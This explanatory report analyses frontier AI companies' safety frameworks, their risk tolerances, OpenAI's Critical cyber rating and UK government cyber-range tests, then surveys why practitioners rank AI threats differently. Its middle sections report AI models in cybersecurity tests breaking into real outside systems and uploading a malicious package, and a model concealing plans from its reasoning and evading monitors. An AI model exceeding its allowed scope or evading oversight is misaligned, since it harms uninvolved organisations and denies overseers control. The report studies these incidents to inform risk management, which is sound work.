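At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did, and the nonprofit SaferAI scored their frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each framework could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on a criterion, with firm commitments ("we will") scoring higher than tentative ones ("we may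 consider").

| Company | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | Below 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | Below 10% |

To score well on tolerance, a company had to describe the most harm it would accept from each kind of risk, express it as a combination of probability and severity, and explain how it chose that level. Most companies described it to some extent. Meta scored 75% on that part because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For misuse, xAI gives figures of "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in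 economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 500 people and cost $10 billion would be well above xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's.

None of the 12 companies said what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind referred to a heightened risk of "severe harm" without defining the term. It also declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

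Stelling and colleagues object that a company without a stated tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the protections it chooses. Outsiders then can't judge the company's tolerance, or easily notice when it accepts more risk. One version of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of "substantially accelerating" it. The next version refers only to "historical rates", which leaves much more room for argument about whether a model has reached the threshold.

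The scores also reflect SaferAI's own preference for numbers. xAI got 50% for describing its limits in words and 13% for risk tolerance as a whole, so the description can't count for much more than a quarter of the mark. A company that described its limits perfectly but thought probabilities were meaningless would lose many marks for a position that some risk experts share. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third overall. Because the researchers scored documents, a company with careful staff and a thin document scores lower than one that makes promises it doesn't keep.

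Some of the scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's May 2025 policy 50%, tied for the highest score, for its commitment to stop if it couldn't put adequate protection in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so it would probably score lower on that criterion today.

Under several frameworks, developers also judge risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had already passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. But if ten developers each add a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, each can accurately call its contribution small even though the combined chance is about 1% a year.

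### What the law asks for

California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers an incentive to make weaker, vaguer commitments, which are harder to violate.

Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For each main risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, the code requires a company to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. Adding estimates of risk to the tiers is optional. The company must leave a safety margin for errors and explain how it uses the tiers to decide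 whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before continuing development or release.

The code requires a company to justify its decision and act on it, which goes further than NIST, which leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. But the company still defines "acceptable" and can comply using capability thresholds alone.

### Should developers state a number?

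Regulators in some older industries do put numbers on acceptable risk. Under AMC 25.1309, the European guidance for large aircraft, regulators accept a system failure that would cause a catastrophe only if its average probability is about one in a billion per flight hour or lower. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators took that rate as the limit for all system failures combined and divided it equally among the roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures they assumed an aircraft has. In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

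A numerical risk limit would help with the problems that SaferAI describes. If a developer raised its limit from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, the change would be obvious, whereas it can quietly reinterpret "severe" or "acceptable". Staff could also compare protections by how much each one reduces the risk counted against the limit. And a government could add up all developers' limits and ask whether the total is tolerable.

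Critics reply that nobody knows the probabilities. Aircraft engineers have records of many millions of flights and can test a part thousands of times, while AI developers have no record of AI catastrophes. Even in nuclear power, meltdowns have been more frequent than the benchmark. Five commercial reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most reactors weren't built to meet the US benchmark, but Fukushima shows how an estimate can fail, because a single tsunami disabled protections that were supposed to back each other up. AI developers also face attackers who look for whatever the estimators overlooked.

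A precise figure can also mislead the people who use it. If a launch requires a risk estimate below 0.02%, a team under pressure can adjust a doubtful assumption until the estimate is low enough, and the executive who approves the launch sees only the final number.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose that developers state how much risk they accept and use that figure to help set capability thresholds. Developers would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. This seems right for now, because it keeps an unreliable risk estimate from deciding a launch by itself but still requires a developer to justify its capability thresholds.

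### Turning a yearly limit into a limit per release

Suppose a developer accepts at most a 0.1% yearly chance that its models cause severe harm, and releases five models a year. It sets aside a fifth of the limit, 0.02%, for harm that models might do during training and testing. The other 0.08% is for released models:

limit per release = 0.08% ÷ 5 = 0.016%, or about 1 in 6,000

The limit for each model covers its whole time in use. If each model stays in use for two years, ten are in use at once, and each can carry a risk of 0.008% a year. Dividing the overall limit this way keeps the combined risk within it even if the models share a weakness, because the chance that at least one causes severe harm can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. But a developer that doubles its number of releases has to halve the limit for each. Capability thresholds don't change with the number of releases,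 because a developer applies them to each model separately.

To check a release against the limit, the developer has to break the risk into parts. Suppose 16 criminal groups will try to use the model for a very large attack, the safeguards fail to stop 1% of them, and 0.1% of those that get through cause severe harm. The total risk is 16 × 1% × 0.1% = 0.016%, exactly the limit.

The developer can test how often its safeguards fail, but the 0.1% is mostly a guess. If the true figure is 1%, the release exceeds the limit tenfold. This supports the critics. But two people who disagree about the release could now discover that they disagree about this one figure, and look for evidence on it.

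### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

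OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework doesn't specify how much risk may remain after safeguards. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this phrase could apply to any level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's advisory group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The original framework was firmer. It allowed release only if OpenAI rated the risk remaining after safeguards "medium" or lower. "Medium" didn't specify an amount of risk either, but OpenAI had set that limit before it had a particular product to launch.

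On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its new model, Astra. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating, its first, and two days later it released GPT-6 Astra.

It is debatable whether OpenAI halted development as promised. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued work that did. It restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before confirming the rating. If OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards by then, it kept its promise. But someone who took "halt" to mean a full stop from the day the company couldn't rule out the danger would say it broke the promise. OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

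OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, ran separate classifiers to catch misuse, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. A monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop the model. Ordinary users could use Astra for defensive work such as code review, but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Initially, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

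In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts of this kind would have an 83% chance of getting past the model at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the classifiers should stop many that the model doesn't, so the chance of success against the whole system is lower. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study had published a limit, such as "fewer than 1% of jailbreaks may succeed", that could be used to judge whether 91.5% is good enough.

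OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model was less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to during sabotage tasks. Monitoring is one of the safeguards, so this increases the residual risk by an unknown amount. A developer with a numerical limit would have had to estimate that amount before launch.

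OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter rating, since the evidence left some room for a lower one. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, far more than GPT-5.6 Sol at each level. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

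The Critical rating soon stopped being exceptional. On October 27, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Terra, which was cheaper than its predecessor, had also reached that level, and that OpenAI had released it to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model, followed. Each model had its own safeguards, but each also adds to the total risk.

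### What the UK's testers found in December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested both Astra models on Zero Energy, its hardest practice network, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Nobody deliberately left a way in. AISI gave the models a connection to the network but no login details, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

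GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Both Astra models did original security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This closely matches one half of OpenAI's definition of Critical, which is carrying out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

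Several conditions made the attacks easier. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team. In a real company, that team would have had many hours to notice the intruder. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, a stage AISI had meant to include. But the attacks might have been more effective with a person guiding the model or a larger budget.

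In the example of the 16 criminal groups, the share of groups that cause severe harm once they get past the safeguards was mostly a guess. This test suggests the share is higher than many people would have guessed a year ago, because breaking into a well-protected network no longer requires a rare expert or much money. A thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total $168,000. The test provides no evidence about how often the safeguards fail, because AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the models only with those safeguards disabled.

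Safeguards on OpenAI's service may also protect the public for only a limited time. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a model as capable at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. Researchers were already growing more worried about cheaper models in August, as Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*.

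### Tests that reached real systems

In mid-2026, several models attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to. They were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into practice targets. OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) recounts that Anthropic's models broke into real systems, and that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that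 Google had confirmed one too. AISI also had an incident in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

Testers had assumed that the test environment was sealed off, and that a model would stay within its task if it wasn't. In Anthropic's tests, staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models acted on what they had been told, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's strict view makes sense because a criminal can also tell a model that the target is only a simulation.

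Developers who run enough tests will almost certainly misconfigure at least one. If 1% of tests have a faulty boundary and a developer runs 500 a year, that chance is over 99%. The consequences of a fault depend on the model, and the evidence conflicts on which models are more likely to make unsanctioned attacks. OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with decoys that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

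One possible explanation is that OpenAI's test closely resembled the incident it had just learned from. A model may learn to avoid one kind of temptation without learning to respect limits in general. AISI used language models to simulate the whole environment, and Astra may have behaved differently if it detected the simulation. OpenAI warns in an update to its system card that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The absence of failures in OpenAI's test is therefore weak evidence about what Astra would do if a real boundary failed.

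### Who paid, and what moved up the list

The outsiders hadn't agreed to take part in these tests, and they had to deal with at least a break-in. OpenAI doesn't estimate Hugging Face's losses in its account of Astra's safeguards. OpenAI was affected too, since it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its systems.

All of these incidents were far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a tolerance written only for catastrophes would have permitted any number of them. The victims might reasonably want a limit on ordinary break-ins too. Small incidents also help estimate the risk of large ones. If the industry had ten such break-ins a year and one in 10,000 led to severe harm, the yearly chance of severe harm would be 0.1%, as much as the developer in the example allowed for all its activities.

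Frontier developers now rank attacks by the model itself higher than they used to. In SaferAI's study, measures against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI's 2025 framework treated a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for research and set no threshold for it. By September 2026, OpenAI was giving unauthorised action by the model the same standing as misuse. It now monitors all use of Astra with tools, inside and outside the company, and requires the model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it. AISI also changed its test environments.

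Other companies have less reason to reorder their lists. OWASP published its 2026 ranking in early August, too early to reflect most of the incidents, and had already moved excessive agency up to third. The incidents also happened in unusual conditions, since testers had told the models to hack. A bank's assistant has no such task, so the bank can reasonably worry more that a stranger's email will mislead the assistant than that the assistant will attack someone unprompted.

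But Hugging Face didn't choose to run OpenAI's test, and someone else's model could attack a bank in the same way. The bank would need much the same defences as against a human intruder, such as patching software promptly, limiting permissions and having staff watch for break-ins at night. It may therefore not need a separate row in its risk register for attacks by a developer's model, as long as its existing row for intrusions allows for more and faster attackers.

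## Whether job, knowledge or experience explains different priorities

In surveys, concern about AI risks is correlated with respondents' knowledge, seniority and type of employer. People often use such differences in background to explain why practitioners disagree about threats. For example, one practitioner might worry more because she has studied attacks on AI, or because her job is to prevent them. But surveys can seldom show what causes what, and some apparent differences between groups come from the wording of the question.

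### No risk came close to a majority

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks, from toxic content to cyberattacks. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds from September to November 2025. In this method, each expert answers privately and gives reasons, then sees the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons, and can revise their answers in the next round. Anonymity discourages people from deferring to famous colleagues, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

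The experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the top risk, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so the experts agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much. About a dozen people separated first place from fifth, so another panel could easily have produced a different order. Even those who chose weapons and cyberattacks may have had different threats in mind, since the category covers both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with an ordinary AI tool.

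### Eighth as a concern, twentieth by severity

Overreliance (trusting or depending on AI too much) came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, included harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The two rankings came from partly different groups of people, because everyone could pick any risk as a top concern, but experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem more prominent, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation fits overreliance well, because overreliance can make people emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and the scale's ten kinds of harm don't include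 emotional harm.

Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The five most severe risks had averages between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave dangerous capabilities, which ranked first, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and false information, which ranked fifth, a 12.8% chance. False information would rank below AI that pursues its own goals, at about 17%, if the risks were ordered by that chance. A catastrophic rating adds only one point to a severe one, although the financial loss is at least ten times larger. Someone concerned mainly with catastrophes could therefore accept all the panel's estimates but rank the risks differently.

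### Did the experts' fields matter?

Saeri and colleagues don't compare the answers of experts from different fields, and their severity ratings couldn't support a fair comparison because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The 34 people who rated environmental harm gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks also gave a figure of 12%. Cybersecurity experts with no knowledge of environmental harm didn't rate it, and they might have put its chance much lower.

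The top concerns would allow a better test, because everyone chose from the same list and the researchers have published their data. If cybersecurity experts picked cyberattacks much more often than others did, that would show a link between people's field and their top concern. It wouldn't show that working in a field makes people worry about its problems, since they may have chosen the field because they already thought those problems were serious.

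Forecasting skill may also affect how people rank threats. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) did. Subject experts may know about dangers that forecasters miss, or they may overestimate the dangers they study.

The study also doesn't report whether the experts' answers converged from one round to the next. If they did, the experts might have learned from one another or just moved towards the majority view. The survey form filled in each person's previous answers, which discouraged changes. Of the 272 experts, 58 didn't finish all three rounds, so answers could also have converged because people with unusual views left.

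The panel wasn't a sample of the people who secure AI systems. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Some panelists had nominated themselves, which probably attracted people who were already concerned. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the analysis.

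They think better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about who is exposed to each risk, while disagreement about who should be responsible depends more on values. When judging severity, the experts differed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is hard to estimate for risks with no historical record. Practitioners have the same difficulty with the theft of model weights.

### Mature programmes and lower perceived risk

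The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 113 security chiefs in April and May 2026. Those with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8 (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*). Chiefs from these two groups would probably rank AI quite differently in their companies' risk registers.

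A mature programme may actually lower the risk. But the same person rated both the programme and the risk, and a chief who has just called the programme mature may be reluctant to call the company exposed. Companies with simple, low-risk uses of AI may also find it easier to build a mature programme. The survey can't separate these explanations. Outside testers could help by attacking the companies' AI systems, without knowing the chiefs' ratings, to see whether the mature programmes stopped more attacks.

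Some evidence suggests that temperament is not the main cause of the gap. A cheerful person might rate everything favourably, so if temperament were the main cause, chiefs who saw little risk today should also have been confident about the next two years. But Nick Kakolowski of IANS says today's risk rating "has little bearing" on that confidence.

Chiefs who were optimistic about the next two years differed from pessimists mainly in what they said about their organisations:

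| What the security chief reported | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| Responsibility for AI governance is clear | 74% | 40% |
| The chief controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

These are associations too, although IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* describes a leadership factor that "swings" optimism by 64 percentage points. Board support might make security chiefs more confident, but confident chiefs might also be better at winning that support. Steve Martano, who works with both IANS and Artico, contrasts the survey with vendors' risk data because it relies entirely on security chiefs' own views. That removes one source of bias, but IANS sells advice to security chiefs and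 Artico recruits them, so a finding that confidence depends on leadership, budget and staff suits both firms.

The employer's ownership may also matter. In another IANS survey, of 500 US security executives, 71% of companies backed by venture capital had increased their security budgets, compared with 52% of publicly listed companies. IANS says ownership shapes a company's willingness to invest in security (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). But venture-backed companies also tend to grow faster, which alone would raise their budgets.

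### What practitioners fear and what they protect

Practitioners' fears don't necessarily determine what their organisations protect. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked more than 300 security professionals about both for their AI Security Decisions Report. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) writes that respondents most often worried about agents' identities (the credentials they use) and the data that flows through agents while they run. These were also among the assets least likely to have dedicated security controls. Respondents reported AI-generated code more often than any other AI asset, but almost nobody named it as their main worry.

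People may worry about agents' identities because nothing protects them yet, so the lack of protection doesn't necessarily mean that organisations ignore their experts. If that is why they worry, a threat could drop down the list as soon as a company bought a product against it, even if the product worked badly. Zeltser and Yu could look for this by asking the same people again next year, after some of their organisations have added controls.

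Respondents most often secured AI with the general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Products made specifically for AI security came last, behind features from AI and cloud providers and controls built in-house. Zeltser thinks it makes sense to start with existing tools, as long as someone checks what those tools miss.

Respondents who said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely to report no dedicated controls as those whose security chief was accountable. But only about 40 people were in the undecided group, and some of their organisations might lack both controls and an accountable person because they have barely started using AI.

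Respondents chose to take part. In a July press release, the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation where Zeltser is a faculty fellow, asked the security community to fill in the survey. People who volunteer are probably more interested in AI security than their colleagues, so the true share of organisations without dedicated controls may be higher than the survey found.

### One survey, two leading threats

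The consultancy PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries from May to July 2026. In its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), 50% of security leaders named attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for, while 40% named cloud threats, 34% third-party breaches and 33% ransomware.

Security and risk leaders were also asked which AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared for. Autonomous botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that act without human direction, came first with 53%, followed by adversarial attacks and data poisoning with 52% each. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the 52% for adversarial attacks as the biggest preparedness gap overall, but that figure comes from this narrower question, where adversarial attacks didn't rank first. The categories are also confusing,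 because data poisoning is normally an attack on AI rather than an attack that uses AI.

Both questions were about preparedness, not danger. A company that has spent ten years preparing for ransomware may still expect to lose more from it than from attacks on its AI. OWASP's voters ranked prompt injection first even though, by OWASP's account, teams already work hard to defend against it. A security chief could therefore have voted for prompt injection in OWASP's survey and left it out of her answer to PwC without contradicting herself.

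PwC offers one comparison by job. Quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption, came seventh among the threats organisations felt least prepared for, but fourth among security chiefs' concerns. PwC suggests that people closest to cyber risk see more urgency. They may well know more about it, but they would also have to organise the replacement of the encryption, which could make the problem seem more pressing to them.

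The wording of a question probably also affects who respondents say is accountable. In PwC's survey of chief executives and security and risk leaders, 17% said the security chief's department was accountable for governing AI and managing its risks, while 29% named the technology department and 26% a dedicated AI leader. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the security chief or central security team was the main party accountable for AI security decisions, though at fewer than half of the organisations. The results are compatible, because "AI governance" includes much besides security and the two surveys asked different kinds of people.

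### Executives and staff may believe different facts

Leaders and staff differ widely in what they believe about their organisations' defences. In a survey reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 65% of top executives said their organisations had tools or processes for responding to data leaks and prompt injections caused by misuse, compared with 35% of staff. The executives were also more optimistic that AI systems would become able to avoid misuse on their own. In its AI survey, the SANS Institute (2026) found that half of leaders believed a formal programme existed, while practitioners disagreed.

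If executives and staff at the same company answered this way, at least one group would be wrong. The executives might have approved a policy that nobody carried out, or the staff might not have heard of a process that exists. Someone could quickly check by asking to see the process and a record of its last use. But if the two groups worked at different companies, both could be right.

These answers would affect rankings even if everyone had the same risk tolerance. Suppose prompt injection would cost a company $500,000 a year without protection and $100,000 with it, and a leak through a supplier would cost $300,000. An executive who believes the protection works would rank the supplier leak first, while an engineer who knows nobody switched it on would rank prompt injection first.

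### Does learning about attacks raise concern?

The best evidence that knowledge matters comes from an older survey of 139 practitioners, most of whom built or studied machine learning systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked them how relevant five attacks were, including poisoning and model stealing. People who reported prior knowledge, especially of attacks on machine learning, rated the attacks as more relevant. Women rated two of the attacks as less relevant than men did, and the other three about the same.

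Grosse and colleagues write that knowledge "increases the concern", but they surveyed each participant only once, so they can't show which came first. Learning how an attack works may make it seem more plausible, but people who are already worried may also read more about attacks. Participants reported their own knowledge, and only about 40 claimed any knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Nine other people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they didn't know enough, hadn't encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their area. The sample therefore probably includes too few people with little knowledge or interest.

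A newer study adds little support. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report that a security background was associated with greater concern about such attacks and a machine learning background wasn't. They surveyed 12 people, some recruited at a 2023 cybersecurity conference. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for security background, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.056 and 0.101 for machine learning background. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no link. The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is much too small to show that one background matters and the other doesn't.

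Running six tests also raises the probability that at least one result will fall below 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides that limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.008. Neither security result is below that, and only one of the two results for a background in privacy is, with a p-value of 0.001.

Experience has even less support as an explanation. Wunder and colleagues found no measurable benefit from years of using CVSS. Grosse and colleagues did find more defences at organisations that had been exposed to attacks or expected to become targets. Attacks may have led those organisations to spend more, but organisations with better defences and monitoring are also more likely to notice attacks.

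### How much access do attackers have?

People may also rank attacks differently because they imagine different attackers. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 AI practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems and compared the answers with what academic papers assumed.

The papers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would in practice. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could change 10 to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of the practitioners got that much of their data from public sources. Attacks that require both the model's weights and a way to submit inputs were possible against only 4.1% of the systems, compared with 34.6% for attacks that don't require the weights. Still, all six types of attack were possible against some of the systems.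 A researcher who had read these papers could easily rank poisoning higher than would an engineer who knew that nobody outside the company could change its data.

In this survey, knowledge of AI security had no detectable link with how much access outsiders had to participants' systems. Together, the two surveys suggest that people who know about attacks worry more about them, even though their systems are no more exposed. That makes it less likely that they worry simply because they face more danger, although the surveys had different participants and access is only one part of danger.

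The figures on access are now a poor guide to language models, because Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and indirect prompt injection requires access to neither the training data nor the weights. An earlier IANS benchmark, which Lagonsin also describes, found that 74% of AI environments already pull in data from external sources, while only 29% of organisations had tried attacking their own systems. The injections that Chen and colleagues collected show that outsiders can add content to some external sources. An engineer who learned in 2023 that attackers rarely have enough access may therefore be using an outdated rule to rank today's threats.

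### Threat hunters and governance staff

Joseph McNamara searches networks for hidden intruders at US Army Cyber Command and has worked as a nurse practitioner for 20 years. His *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently* describes a hospital that introduces an AI tool for triage or medical notes. Governance staff ask about privacy notices, contracts, regulation and human oversight, while threat hunters ask whether an attacker could slowly degrade the tool's output and whether anyone would notice.

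McNamara attributes the difference to "professional habit", formed over years of watching well-designed systems fail. But this is one person's account, and suspicious people may be more likely to become threat hunters. His career also complicates the contrast, since he says he has seen tired staff defer to automated recommendations in both clinics and security operations.

The two groups may not disagree. A hospital pays its governance staff to prevent fines and its threat hunters to find intruders, so each group lists the problems it has to solve. If both groups ranked the same ten threats by expected harm to patients, their lists might be much more similar.

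### When the sponsor sells the remedy

Companies that pay for surveys also decide what to ask. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of security chiefs who were fully confident they knew where their AI agents were were still highly concerned about excessive access. They may be right, since excessive agency ranks third on OWASP's list. But Okta sells access-control software, and a survey that concentrates on access can't show whether respondents would have put another threat first.

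Sponsors can also influence how survey results are presented. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* calls it alarming that 25% of organisations have no controls specific to AI. NeuralTrust sells such controls. By Zeltser's reasoning, some of those organisations may have sensibly started with the tools they already own. PwC, which sells managed security services, concludes from its own survey that managed services have become essential.

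This bias doesn't mean that the companies invented or altered their numbers. Readers can guard against it by looking up the exact question and possible answers, and checking whether the sponsor's speciality was the only serious option.

### Separating the causes

An experiment could show whether background changes priorities. Researchers could give 300 practitioners the same description of a company, with the same threats, costs and risk tolerance, and ask them to rank the threats. Before ranking, a random half would take a short course on attacks against AI. If that half ranked those attacks higher, the course must have caused the difference. Kakkad and colleagues already have suitable material, a hacking game in which students poison a model's training data, but they used it to measure students' interest in the subject, not their priorities.

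The researchers could test the effect of the job in the same way. They could tell a random half of the participants that they would be responsible for any security incident, and the other half that they would be responsible for the company's profits. If the first group ranked threats as security chiefs do and the second as business managers do, whatever their real jobs, incentives would explain more of the disagreement than training or temperament.

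Some participants should also rank the same threats again a few months later, without having taken a course or changed roles in between. If their rankings change as much as the severity ratings did in Wunder and colleagues' follow-up, part of the difference between any two practitioners' rankings is due to the same person answering differently on different days.
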